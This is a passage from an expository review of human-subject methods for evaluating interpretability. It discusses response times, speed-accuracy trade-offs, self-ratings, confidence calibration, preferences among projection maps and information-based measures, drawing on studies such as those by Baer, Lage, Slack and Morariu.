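*An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared four formats: decision tables, decision trees, ordinary rules, and "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several inputs in one formula. According to Piltaver and colleagues, business students with no experience of these formats used them to classify cases, check whether a classifier agreed with a statement, and judge whether two classifiers were equivalent. The students were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables, and voted them the easiest to use.

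A result like this is easy to interpret because it doesn't require deciding whether speed matters more than accuracy. Familiarity could still explain part of the result, since business students have probably seen many more tables than decision trees.

In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), Narayanan, Chen and colleagues asked which kinds of added complexity slow people down. They recruited 600 people on Mechanical Turk and showed them rules describing what an alien likes to eat. One rule recommended fruit and grains if it was the weekend and windy, and another line defined "windy" as the alien coughing or checking the news. Participants saw some facts about the alien and a suggested meal, then said whether the meal fitted the rules. Other participants did the same with symptoms and medicines. Because the rules were about aliens, nobody could rely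 on what they already knew about food or medicine.

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, repeated the experiment with 900 new recruits and two more tasks. In one, participants had to work out a suitable recommendation themselves. In the other, they had to say whether changing one fact would change whether a recommendation was right. Both studies estimated how many seconds each addition to the rules cost:

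| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues: recipes / medicines | Lage and colleagues: recipes / medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | +3.8 / +3.3 | +1.0 / +1.2 |
| One more item in each recommendation | +1.3 / +1.7 | +1.6 / +2.4 |
| One more new concept, such as "windy" | +8.4 / +4.6 | +5.9 / +6.0 |
| One more repetition of the relevant facts | +2.4 / +2.1 | +0.9 / +1.9 |
| Writing concepts out in full instead of naming them | −15.3 / −11.8 | −7.9 / −13.0 |

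Only the last change and the addition of new concepts had significant effects in both settings of both studies. An extra line added about three times as much time in the first study as in the second, even though the rules looked much the same. The direction of an effect therefore seems more likely than its size in seconds to carry over to another experiment.

The added complexity had little effect on accuracy in the first study and no significant effect in the second. Both teams told participants to put accuracy first and speed second, so people probably dealt with harder rules by taking longer. Measuring time is most useful in this situation, because when people can reach the right answer by working long enough, accuracy may hardly differ between an easy explanation and a tedious one.

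People were faster when the rules spelled out each concept instead of giving it a name, which neither team expected. Each question was about a different alien, so participants had to learn what "windy" meant and then had no further use for it. An engineer who uses the same model every day might save time with named concepts after learning them. Lage and colleagues suggest testing whether the result changes when a concept is more familiar or occurs more often.

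Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tried to predict task time from the number of operations a model performs. At each branch of a decision tree, the program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached the end, and compares the value with a threshold. By their count, an input needs 17 operations if it passes through five branches and 32 if it passes through ten.

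The researchers recruited 1,000 people through the website Prolific and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed a simple addition check and said they had really tried. Each participant worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a small neural network with one hidden layer of three units. The neural network appeared as a worksheet of multiplications and additions. After calculating the model's answer for one input, participants had to say what it would be if one of the input values changed slightly, which they could get right half the time by guessing.

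| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% |

People took longer as the number of operations rose, unsurprisingly, since the worksheets made them carry out the operations one by one. Accuracy clearly fell with the number of operations only for decision trees. The other two models covered narrower ranges of operation counts that didn't overlap, so the experiment couldn't separate the effect of more operations from that of a different model.

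Participants answered the second question much faster than the first. Slack and colleagues take this as a sign that people reasoned about the change instead of recalculating everything. That is plausible for decision trees, since accuracy stayed at 77 percent. For the neural network, accuracy on the second question wasn't significantly better than chance, so many of the quick answers may have been guesses. The screen for that question also had no boxes for new calculations, which would have discouraged people from starting again.

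Some people spent more than 30 minutes on the first question about the neural network. Slack and colleagues suspect these people feared losing their payment if they gave up. Without that fear, they might have given up quickly, and some of the shortest times might have been for the hardest model.

### From rules to pictures

These results may not carry over to visualizations of neural networks. Someone given a list of rules can work out the answer by following them, so their response time mostly reflects how long that takes. A feature visualization comes with no such procedure, and looking at it for another minute may or may not reveal what the images have in common. A long response time could therefore mean careful comparison or confusion, and the experimenter needs accuracy scores to help tell which. In Borowski and colleagues' experiment, people were both faster and more accurate with natural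 exemplars than with synthetic images, so the times supported a conclusion that the accuracy scores had already justified.

Researchers still report task time, sometimes without a baseline. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) used a decision tree to approximate a program that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man. They showed the tree to 50 participants and asked which action it would choose in each of four situations. They say response time reflects "the efficiency of interpretability" and plot the distribution of times for each question.

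The plot can't show whether the tree is efficient, because no participants used a table, a list of rules or a different tree. The tree's conditions also refer to numbered features that a neural network extracted from the screen, and Qian and colleagues acknowledge that these features have no explicit meaning. So a participant can check whether feature 13 exceeds 0.81 and move to the next branch without learning anything about ghosts or pellets.

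The questions may have been unusually easy. The thresholds in the paper's worked example are 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08, but almost all the values in the participants' questions are in the hundreds or thousands. If the tree's other thresholds are similarly small, people could have made most of the comparisons at a glance. At most, the times show how quickly people can follow the branches of this tree.

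### Combining speed and accuracy

A difference can show up in how long people take but not in their accuracy, or the reverse. In the easiest task that Piltaver and colleagues set, people used a tree to classify an animal, and 98 percent of their answers were correct. Longer paths through the tree had no effect on accuracy but significantly increased the time in 13 of 18 comparisons. In the hardest task, people used a tree to find a property that was unusual for a class of animals, such as flightlessness in birds. Data-mining experts typically took about 20 seconds and students about 23, but 89 percent of the experts' answers were correct, compared with 64 percent of the students'.

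The two measures can also favour different pictures. Suppose people answer a two-choice question correctly 90 percent of the time with picture A, taking 10 seconds on average, and 75 percent of the time with picture B, taking 6 seconds. A is better on accuracy and B on speed. One way to combine them is to divide the average time by the accuracy, which gives the number of seconds spent per correct answer:

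| | Accuracy | Seconds per answer | Seconds per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture A | 90% | 10 | 11.1 |
| Picture B | 75% | 6 | 8.0 |
| Guessing without looking | 50% | 1 | 2.0 |

B beats A on this score, but guessing scores better than either, so the score is a poor measure of interpretability. A better version would leave out lucky guesses. If people either know the answer or guess blindly, they know it in 80 percent of trials with A and 50 percent with B. They spend $10/0.8 = 12.5$ seconds per known answer with A and $6/0.5 = 12$ with B, so almost all of B's advantage disappears. The information transfer rate is another way to combine time and accuracy.

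The right balance between speed and accuracy depends on the consequences of mistakes. Suppose someone eventually notices every mistake and needs $c$ seconds to fix it. The average total time per question is then $10 + 0.1c$ seconds with visualization A and $6 + 0.25c$ seconds with visualization B. B is better if fixing a mistake takes less than about 27 seconds, and A is better if it takes longer. For an engineer who would retrain a network because of a wrong answer, saving four seconds per question matters very little.

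If participants answer faster but make more mistakes with picture B than with picture A, the two pictures might still be equally clear, because participants may have hurried more with B. Most people can answer faster if they accept more mistakes, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. To check for this, the experimenter could set the same deadline for both pictures, then repeat the test with other deadlines. If people who have 6 seconds are right 82 percent of the time with A and 75 percent with B, A is the better picture at that speed.

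*An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage et al., 2019), a longer report on the alien experiments, describes pilot studies in which time limits or instructions to answer quickly made people much less accurate. As time ran out, participants preferred to guess rather than leave a question unanswered. The researchers expect that with a time limit, explanations would have differed in accuracy instead of response time. A deadline makes most sense when the real task has one, and participants should practise with it first.

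### Choices about the clock

The experimenter has to decide when the clock starts. Narayanan et al. and Lage et al. timed participants from when the question appeared until they pressed the submit button. This time includes reading the question and operating the controls, which can take longer in one condition than another. One of Piltaver et al.'s tasks took longer partly because people had to click once for every level of the tree, while the other tasks needed a single click. Participants could instead study the picture before the question appears and the clock starts, but then a picture that takes five minutes to learn could appear very quick to use. Recording study time and answer time separately would be safer.

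Researchers also have to decide whether to include the times for wrong answers. Both studies with aliens counted only the times for correct ones, which removes many careless guesses but can distort the comparison. Suppose a test has five easy questions, which take people 5 seconds each, and five hard ones, which take 15. With one picture, people get everything right, so their average time for correct answers is 10 seconds. With another, they spend just as long on every question but get all the hard ones wrong, so their average for correct answers is 5 seconds and the worse picture looks twice as fast. Reporting the times for all answers as well would show that people were equally fast with both.

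Response times are also skewed, because they can't fall below zero but have no upper limit. If five people take 6, 7, 8, 9 and 60 seconds, the mean is 18, although four of them took less than 10. The median, or middle value, is 8. Piltaver and colleagues used medians and quartiles for this reason. But the median may be the same whether nobody gets stuck on a picture or four people in ten get stuck for a minute, so it helps to show the whole distribution.

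Some researchers remove extreme times. Lage and colleagues excluded six people who had spent more than five minutes on one question, assuming that something had distracted them. A five-minute limit is reasonable for a short list of rules, but it would have removed people who were still calculating in Slack and colleagues' experiment. The limit should suit the task, and the experimenter should set it before seeing the data.

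Lage and colleagues subtracted each participant's average from their times, so that a slow reader didn't make a particular set of rules look difficult. Participants also had an incentive to rush, since they earned a flat $3 for an experiment that took about 19 minutes on average. To filter out people who rushed, the researchers required correct answers to a set of practice questions, but this left only 367 of the 900 recruits. The results therefore describe people who were fairly good at following logical rules, and others might have struggled much more with the complicated ones.

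Participants also get faster with practice. When Piltaver and colleagues tested an early version of their survey, people did better on later questions. Beginners learned tricks such as keeping the mouse pointer on their current place in the tree. The researchers then required a correct answer to a test question before each task and varied the order so that every question appeared equally often in each position. Varying the order prevents practice from favouring one question over another on average. But people may improve more with one picture than with another, and an unfamiliar picture may look worse in a short experiment than it would after a week of use. Comparing the first few trials with the last few for each picture would give some indication of how much people improve with it.

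## Asking people: ratings, confidence and preference

Experimenters measure accuracy and response time by observing participants doing a task. They can also ask participants what they think, which takes a few seconds and requires no answer key. After a two-choice trial about the channel that responds to dog fur, for example, they might ask participants whether they understand what the channel responds to, how sure they are that they picked the right photograph, or whether they would have preferred synthetic images or natural exemplars.

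A rating of understanding is about the model, confidence is about one answer, and preference is about the pictures, though these questions are easy to confuse. A participant may be sure of an answer because one query is obviously a terrier, but have little idea what the channel responds to in general. The same participant may prefer synthetic images because they are more interesting to look at.

An experimenter can easily check whether a participant's confidence in an answer was justified by seeing whether the answer was right. Checking a rating of understanding takes a separate test of what the participant can do. A preference can't be wrong, but people may prefer the visualization that teaches them less.

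### Ratings of understanding

The Explanation Satisfaction Scale is a widely used questionnaire in which people rate how much they agree with seven statements about an explanation. The statements include whether they understand how the system works and whether the explanation is detailed enough and seems complete. Researchers usually report the average rating or the percentage of people who agree. According to Baer and colleagues, nobody has validated the scale psychometrically, so its construct validity is uncertain.

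Some of the statements are hard for anyone to judge. To know whether a heatmap is complete, for instance, a person would have to know what it leaves out.

Baer and colleagues compared answers to five of these statements with a forward-simulation test. They left out the other two because answering them requires knowing how to use the model or how accurate it is. Their 200 participants saw line graphs of a quantity that wandered up and down at random over 200 time steps. Somewhere in each graph, the researchers had added a 30-step peak or valley. Participants had to predict whether an AI would put the graph in class A or class B, without being told that A meant a peak and B meant a valley.

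The AI was simulated and its answers always followed the rule, so the researchers knew what a correct explanation would be and could make it worse by a chosen amount. A heatmap on each graph highlighted the part that had supposedly determined the answer. For one group, the heatmap covered the added peak or valley exactly. For the other three, the researchers moved it sideways until it overlapped the peak or valley by 85, 70 or 55 percent. The heatmaps looked equally convincing in all four groups.

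Even a perfect heatmap showed participants only where to look, not what to look for, so they still had to work out the answer. Without a heatmap, they would have struggled to find the right place, because the random wandering produced peaks and valleys of about the same size. Participants made 20 practice predictions with feedback and 20 test predictions without feedback, then described the AI's rule in their own words and rated the explanations.

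| Overlap with the right place | Participants | Average accuracy | Standard deviation | Named the right rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 23.7 | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17.9 | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 13.1 | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 12.5 | 2 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70 and 55 percent than at 100 percent. It differed little between 70 and 55 percent, and the researchers could rule out a further drop of 10 points or more. They couldn't tell whether accuracy was lower at 85 percent than at 100 percent, because the confidence interval ran from 14.8 points worse to 1.7 points better.

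The averages don't show that some people learned the task and others didn't. With perfect heatmaps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 test predictions right, while many others stayed near chance. With 70 or 55 percent overlap, nobody got more than 15 right.

Ratings of understanding fell much less than this would suggest. With perfect heatmaps, 59 percent of participants agreed that they understood how the AI worked. At 70 percent overlap, 40 percent agreed. At 55 percent overlap, 37 percent agreed, even though this group predicted the AI's answers barely better than chance after 20 practice trials.

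Many of them probably had a definite but wrong idea of the rule. In the 55 percent group, 33 of the 48 participants named some other property, such as the overall trend of the graph. A slightly misplaced heatmap still highlights something, perhaps a slope beside the peak, and a participant can build a sensible theory around it. The faulty mushroom heatmaps similarly made everyone think that the network used the cap.

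The ratings changed in the right direction, so a researcher could have used them to identify which group had the better heatmaps, but they were rather insensitive. With about 50 people in each group, a gap like the one between 59 and 40 percent would occur by chance about one time in twenty if the groups felt the same. The gap in accuracy between the same two groups would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

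### Why ratings agree with each other but not with accuracy

The five ratings correlated strongly with one another, with coefficients from .65 to .83. Someone who found the explanations helpful also tended to find them detailed and complete. Psychologists often summarize this kind of consistency with a coefficient called alpha. For $k$ statements with an average correlation of $\bar r$, its standardized form is

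$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}.$$

Even if all the correlations had been .65, the bottom of the range, five statements would give an alpha of .90, which most researchers would consider excellent. Yet no rating had a correlation above .24 with prediction accuracy. The questionnaire was therefore consistent, but it mostly measured something other than the ability to predict the AI. This may have been general satisfaction, since a person who likes an explanation can easily agree with every favourable statement about it.

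Baer and colleagues point out that the average correlation across the four groups is partly misleading. In the group with perfect heatmaps, the correlations with accuracy ranged from .28 to .43. In the other groups, most were close to zero, although the correlation between helpfulness ratings and accuracy reached .25 at 85 percent overlap and .22 at 55 percent.

Some of this drop was inevitable. If everyone in the 55 percent group had guessed, luck would have given their scores a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/20}$, or about 11 percentage points. The actual figure was 12.5, so most of the differences between these participants were probably luck, and no questionnaire could have predicted them. The same is largely true at 70 percent overlap. But luck doesn't explain the result at 85 percent overlap, where the standard deviation was 17.9 and some people predicted very well, yet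 their ratings did little to identify them.

Baer and colleagues also divided the group with perfect heatmaps into people who scored at least 80 percent and people who scored less. The correlations were between .21 and .33 for the high scorers and between −.15 and .10 for the others. These estimates are imprecise because each half contained fewer than 30 people, and dividing people by accuracy narrows the range of scores within each half. If the pattern is real, it's a problem for anyone who relies on ratings, because experimenters most need to identify the people who haven't understood.

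### Predicting well and naming the wrong rule

Accurate prediction may not show understanding either, and the experiment provides some support for this. Of the 23 participants who scored at least 80 percent with perfect heatmaps, only 12 named the right rule, while 9 named a wrong one and 2 reported no pattern.

There are several possible reasons. Participants may have learned to associate certain shapes under the highlighted region with each class without noticing that the shapes were peaks and valleys. They may also have known the rule but struggled to put it into words, since most people rarely have to describe the shape of a graph. Or the researchers may have misjudged some short replies. Two of them sorted all the replies independently and initially disagreed about 27 of the 200.

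The opposite mismatch also occurred. With 85 percent overlap, 17 people named the right rule, but only 8 of them scored at least 80 percent. This is easier to explain, because someone can know that peaks and valleys matter and still pick the wrong one when the heatmap is out of place. A reply that only mentioned "peaks" could also count as correct.

Speith and colleagues treat predicting and explaining as different abilities, and these participants often had one without the other. A weak correlation between ratings and accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong. A participant who predicted the AI well but couldn't explain its behavior might reasonably have disagreed with "I understand how the AI works". But this distinction doesn't justify the ratings in the groups with the worst heatmaps, where people claimed understanding far more often than they could either predict the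 AI or name its rule. Only 2 of the 48 people in the 55 percent group named the rule.

### When self-ratings follow performance

Self-ratings aren't always this far from performance. Icke and Rosenberg (2012), in *Visual and semantic interpretability of projections of high dimensional data*, showed 20 people formulas of the kind that can define the axes of a projection, each for ten seconds. After each formula, participants had to write it down from memory and rate how easy it was to understand, from 0 (very easy) to 1 (very difficult).

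Across 25 formulas, the ratings correlated at .94 with the number of people who made mistakes. The median rating was 0 for $\log(x)$, which everyone reproduced correctly, and 0.875 for a formula with eight operands and nine operators, which nobody reproduced correctly.

This correlation is across formulas, whereas Baer and colleagues' are across people. A group can be good at telling hard formulas from easy ones even if its members are poor judges of their own ability. Baer and colleagues' ratings also looked better as group averages, which were highest for the best heatmaps. Self-ratings may be more useful for comparing explanations than for finding out which people have understood them.

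The tasks also gave people different evidence to judge by. People writing down a long formula from memory can usually tell when they've forgotten half of it. With a misplaced heatmap, they can apply a wrong rule to one graph after another without noticing, at least once the feedback stops. Remembering a formula for a few seconds also requires less understanding than using it to interpret a scatterplot, so the close match may not extend to harder tasks.

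### Confidence in a particular answer

Experimenters ask about confidence after each answer, so one participant can provide many confidence ratings, each paired with a result. Borowski and colleagues used three levels of confidence, while other studies use four or a scale from 0 to 100.

The average of all these ratings isn't very informative. If $a$ is the fraction of answers that are correct, the average confidence is

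$$\bar c = a\,c_{\text{right}} + (1-a)\,c_{\text{wrong}},$$

where $c_{\text{right}}$ and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ are the averages for right and wrong answers. A high $\bar c$ can mean that people were often right and knew it, or that they were often wrong and didn't notice. A picture that helps people should raise their confidence in right answers without raising it as much in wrong ones.

A pilot study with 33 people shows how much the overall average can hide. *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) compared visualizations from four image classifiers that identify bird species. One used Grad-CAM, a common method for making heatmaps. The other three, ProtoViT, PDiscoFormer and the researchers' own IsoPartFormer, base their decisions on parts of the image and show how each part contributed.

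In each trial, participants saw a photograph of a bird and four explanations, each showing the model's evidence for a different species. They didn't see the names of the species. They had to pick the explanation that belonged to the bird's true species and rate their confidence on a four-point scale. Each method had 99 trials. The last column of this table follows from the others by the formula above:

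| Method | Correct answers | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43.4% | 2.95 | 2.32 | 2.59 |
| Grad-CAM | 40.4% | 2.70 | 2.34 | 2.49 |
| ProtoViT | 39.4% | 2.51 | 2.42 | 2.46 |
| PDiscoFormer | 25.3% | 2.40 | 2.54 | 2.50 |

Average confidence is almost the same for all four methods, and PDiscoFormer ranks second even though its users did no better than random guessing among the four explanations. The methods differ greatly when the ratings for right and wrong answers are separated. People using IsoPartFormer were noticeably more confident when they were right, while those using PDiscoFormer were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

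The reversal for PDiscoFormer could easily be chance, because it rests on only 25 correct answers. Tomczyk and colleagues report a significant difference in accuracy between IsoPartFormer and PDiscoFormer (p = 0.02), but they didn't test the confidence ratings in this way. IsoPartFormer's advantage in accuracy over the other two methods was far from significant. Differences between people might also explain some of the gaps in confidence. If the most self-assured participants happened to be good at recognizing birds, average confidence would be higher for right answers even if nobody could tell their own right answers from their wrong ones. Comparing each person's confidence in their right and wrong answers would avoid this problem, but it takes more than the three trials per method that each participant had.

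The task counted only the bird's true species as correct, so participants who correctly predicted a model's mistake were marked wrong. That makes sense if people will use the model to identify birds. A study of how well people understand the model should instead split the confidence ratings by whether they predicted the model's answer. Tomczyk and colleagues recorded these predictions too, and participants picked the model's choice most often with IsoPartFormer (51.5 percent of trials) and least often with PDiscoFormer (33.3 percent).

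In another task, people saw one explanation and rated how confident they were that the model's hidden prediction was right. With PDiscoFormer, participants accepted 78 percent of the right predictions and 76 percent of the wrong ones, which is close to blind trust. Grad-CAM did best, with an AUROC of 0.65. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 means the ratings separate right from wrong predictions no better than chance. IsoPartFormer scored only 0.57, so a picture can help people judge their own answers without helping them judge the model's.

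Confidence can also be misplaced when the visualization is accurate. Colin and colleagues' participants were most confident about DINOv2, the model with the lowest localizability, but the heatmaps in that study might have been inaccurate. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues ruled this out by using models simple enough to explain perfectly. These were decision trees and logistic regressions that predicted disease risk from measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI).

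The 200 participants saw four kinds of explanation: a bar chart of how important each measurement was, a plot of how the prediction changed with two of the measurements, a sentence describing a change that would have led to a different prediction, and the model itself. For each explanation, they judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation could settle only one of the two. For instance, the plot of glucose and BMI shows whether raising a person's glucose would change their prediction, but not whether glucose and BMI matter more than the other five measurements, because it holds those constant.

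When the explanation could settle whether a statement was true, people who answered correctly were significantly more confident than people who didn't, for all four kinds of explanation. When it couldn't, people who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than people who answered correctly. This difference was significant for the bar chart and the model itself, but not for the plot or the sentence.

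If we read the 0-to-100 confidence scale as a percentage chance of being right, people were only a little overconfident about statements that the explanation could settle, with average confidence of 72 and accuracy of about 64 percent. For statements it couldn't settle, average confidence was 67, but even with the best kind of explanation only 39 percent of people recognized that they couldn't infer the answer.

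This comparison may be flawed because an unsure person would naturally choose "cannot infer", so correct answers to these statements may have come from people with low confidence. Xuan and colleagues checked for this and found that less confident participants chose "cannot infer" only slightly more often than average (1.95 times in eight questions, compared with 1.88). That makes it less likely that generally unconfident people chose the option because they were unsure, but it doesn't show whether usually confident people did so on the few occasions when they felt unsure.

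The overconfidence is harder to dismiss, because so few people got these statements right. It was also worst for the bar chart and the plot. People rated these the easiest explanations to understand and did best on the statements that could be judged from them, but they were more likely to read things into them that weren't there. Researchers who asked only about what the explanations showed would have found high accuracy, high ratings and justified confidence, and would have missed these mistakes.

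### Choosing between pictures

Asking which picture people prefer avoids some problems with rating scales. One person's 4 may be another person's 3, but both can say which of two pictures is better. Preference questions are especially common in research on projections, where some researchers define interpretability by the answers.

Bibal and Frénay asked 40 students to choose the t-SNE maps that made it clearer how the computer had placed handwritten digits, or to say that they had no preference. The researchers used a wide range of perplexity settings to make the maps, which contained between two and six different digits. The students made 3,294 choices in total.

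The formula that Bibal and Frénay fitted to these choices gives each map a score $s = \beta_1 m_1 + \beta_2 m_2 + \dots$, where each $m$ is one measurable property of the map and each $\beta$ is a weight. The probability that a student prefers map $i$ to map $j$ depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

If the two maps' scores are equal, a student is equally likely to choose either one. If map $i$ scores one point higher, the probability that the student chooses it is 73 percent. A program finds the weights that make the students' actual choices most probable.

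The researchers used 30 choices from each of the 30 students who had made at least that many, so that a few enthusiastic students would not dominate the result. They fitted the weights to the choices of two-thirds of the students and predicted the choices of the rest, repeating this for 1,000 random splits. The fitted formula matched 76.4 percent of the choices.

The best single property, how well a map preserves neighbours, agreed with 71.5 percent. If seven of a digit's ten nearest neighbours in the original data are also among its ten nearest on the page, the map has preserved 70 percent of them. The measure combines these percentages over all digits and many neighbourhood sizes. Three measures of how well the map separated the different digits agreed with 65.6 to 68.5 percent, even though students said in interviews that they looked for separate clusters. Counting how many different digits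 the map contained agreed with 63.6 percent.

This result is encouraging because preserving neighbours is a kind of faithfulness. The students couldn't see the original distances, but they know what digits look like and may have noticed when similar shapes ended up far apart. Maps that preserve neighbours may also tend to look tidier.

In the interviews, two students gave a less promising reason for choosing a map. When they had no other preference, they chose a map because it looked like a clock, with the 1s on the left, the 2s at the top, the 3s on the right and the 4s at the bottom. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) explains that a map's rotation is arbitrary in methods such as t-SNE. The same map upside down would contain exactly the same information.

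A formula that predicts preferences will also learn to predict choices like these if they are common enough. Its score of 76.4 percent measures how well it predicts students' choices. It does not measure whether the students could have used the maps they chose to answer a question about the data.

### Later work on preferences

Predicting opinions about scatterplots from several measurements predates the digit experiment. In another part of their study, Icke and Rosenberg asked the same 20 people to rate 40 scatterplots of classified data, without telling them what made a plot good. The best of ten computed measures explained 55 percent of the variation in the median ratings, and a weighted combination of six explained 86 percent. But on two of the four datasets, some single measures did better than the combination. With only 40 plots, the weights may also partly fit chance features of this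 set.

Bibal and Frénay (2019), in *Measuring Quality and Interpretability of Dimensionality Reduction Visualizations*, argued that a good projection has to be both accurate and interpretable, because a clear pattern is useless if it isn't in the data. They proposed fitting a formula with measures of both, and warned that people might ignore accuracy when they judge a projection. To counter this, they suggested showing participants how much information the projection had lost, or marking where it was wrong.

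In *Predicting User Preferences of Dimensionality Reduction Embedding Quality*, Morariu, Bibal and colleagues (2023) used only collections of images, to give participants some evidence of accuracy. Each map showed the images as thumbnails, so participants could see whether very different images had ended up side by side. The 54 participants, most of whom knew something about machine learning, saw eight maps of the same collection at a time. They had 15 points to distribute among the maps, with at most four for any one map, and could also mark a map as bad. The study covered 11 collections, from handwritten digits to photographs of buildings, and seven projection methods.

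When the researchers compared the maps in pairs, an average of 18.5 percent of judgments went against the majority. The figure was 11 percent for photographs of single objects and 24 percent for tourist sights in Oxford. People generally agreed less about the collections they found harder to judge.

This disagreement limits how well any formula can do. A formula that always gave the majority's answer would match only about 81.5 percent of individual judgments. The paper's best ranking model was right on 70.0 percent of pairs from a collection it hadn't seen, nearly two-thirds of the way from guessing to that limit. The 78.1 percent reported in the paper's conclusion covers only pairs on which at least 80 percent of people agreed.

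A simpler model that only separated good maps from bad ones did very well on new collections, with an AUROC of about 0.90. On maps from a projection method it hadn't seen, its AUROC fell to 0.63, which seriously limits its use for predicting whether people will like a new method.

People's preferences among maps also seemed to differ from those in the digit study. A measure of neighbour preservation was again the most important in a simple linear model, but performance dropped by only about two percentage points when Morariu and colleagues removed all the measures that compared the map with the original data. They concluded that people pay more attention to the layout of the points than to the accuracy of the map. The layout measures may have made up for some of the missing information, since accurate maps often have recognizable layouts. Even so, a formula can apparently predict most of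 people's preferences without using the original data.

Morariu and colleagues seem too confident that participants would have noticed any attractive but misleading maps because they could see the images. An exaggerated gap between two kinds of flower is harder to spot from thumbnails than a flower placed among cars. Participants would probably miss the exaggerated clusters in a t-SNE map like Bergam and colleagues' examples, because similar items still lie close together on it.

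People grasp a scatterplot at once, which De Bodt and colleagues see as both the main strength of these maps and their main danger, because "a visual impression can be misleading, yet hard to overcome". They recommend looking at maps from several methods, testing any apparent discovery independently and, when a map is important to an argument, reporting a measure such as the fraction of neighbours preserved.

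De Bodt and colleagues also show why people can't sensibly prefer one map without knowing its purpose. They projected data from 20,300 cells from lab-grown brain tissue, collected at ages from 0 to 120 days. A method called PHATE arranged the cells along a path from young to old, while the t-SNE map emphasized separate clusters and didn't show this continuous development. Someone who likes tidy clusters would probably choose the t-SNE map, which is reasonable for finding types of cell but poor for studying how they develop. Morariu and colleagues deliberately gave their participants no specific task, so their results don't show which map people would have chosen for either purpose.

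### What self-reports are good for

Self-reports are the obvious evidence about a participant's experience, because people know best whether they find a picture tiring, confusing or pleasant to look at. Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants, for example, called the synthetic images exhausting. Such reactions can affect whether people are willing to use a tool. An engineer who dislikes a set of heatmaps may stop opening them and so learn nothing from them, even if the heatmaps help other people predict the model well. Asking whether the engineer would use the heatmaps again is a reasonable first check, but counting how often the engineer opens them over the next month would be better evidence.

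Complaints can also show a designer what to fix. Even with perfect heatmaps, fewer than 35 percent of Baer and colleagues' participants agreed that the explanations seemed complete. The explanations were in fact incomplete, because the heatmaps never showed whether the AI was detecting a peak or a valley. Open questions can be even more useful. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, 23 participants described only the heatmap, not the graph beneath it. They may not have realized that they were supposed to look at the graph. Accuracy scores alone couldn't have revealed this problem, which needs a different solution from a misplaced heatmap.

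Comments can also reveal what people see in a projection. One of Morariu and colleagues' participants noticed that a map of faces had grouped them by person and not by emotion. An experimenter who reads this comment knows which pattern the participant found and can check whether it exists in the data. If the participant had only rated the map three out of four, the experimenter would have learned only that they liked it.

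An accuracy score doesn't distinguish confident mistakes from hesitant ones, so detecting false confidence requires asking people how confident they are. Suppose people make 20 mistakes in 100 trials with each of two pictures, but are very confident in 2 of those mistakes with picture A and 15 with picture B. If an engineer double-checks every answer they aren't very confident about, and catches every mistake among them, 2 errors will remain with picture A and 15 with picture B. Experimenters should count confident mistakes separately and include questions that the picture can't answer, because Xuan and colleagues' participants were most overconfident about those.

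## Measuring information gained

Accuracy, response time and self-ratings can each favour a different visualization. An experimenter who wants a single number can measure how much information people's answers contain about the model. Information theory defines this amount exactly if the experimenter can list the possible answers in advance.

### Uncertainty in bits

Suppose a classifier labels half of a set of film reviews positive and half negative. Someone who hasn't seen its output for a particular review faces an even choice between two possibilities, and information theorists call that much uncertainty one bit. The general formula for the uncertainty, or entropy, of an output $Y$ is

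$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\log_2 p(y),$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability of each possible output. Nine equally likely outputs give 3.17 bits. If the classifier labelled 99 percent of the reviews positive, the entropy would be only 0.08 bits, because anyone could guess its output.

The mutual information between a person's answer $X$ and the output $Y$ is the amount by which learning the answer reduces uncertainty about the output:

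$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}.$$

$H(Y \mid X)$ is the average uncertainty that remains once we know the answer. The fraction on the right compares how often an answer and an output occur together to how often they would if they were independent.

Take a person who predicts the classifier correctly 75 percent of the time and is equally good with both labels. "Positive" coincides with a positive output in 37.5 percent of trials, compared with 25 percent by chance, and the same goes for "negative". Each of the two possible mistakes occurs in 12.5 percent of trials. The mutual information is therefore

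$$2 \times 0.375\log_2 1.5 + 2 \times 0.125\log_2 0.5 \approx 0.19 \text{ bits}.$$

For any accuracy $a$ in a balanced test of this kind, the sum simplifies to

$$I = 1 + a\log_2 a + (1-a)\log_2(1-a).$$

Improving accuracy from 50 to 60 percent adds only 0.03 bits of information, while improving it from 90 to 100 percent adds 0.47. If people either know the answer or guess, both improvements mean that they know the answer in another 20 percent of trials. Switching from accuracy to information can therefore change which of two improvements looks larger.

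### Highlighted words in film reviews

Schmidt and Biessmann score an explanation method by how much it increases the information transfer rate compared with giving no explanation. The rate is $I(X;Y)/t$, where $t$ is the average response time.

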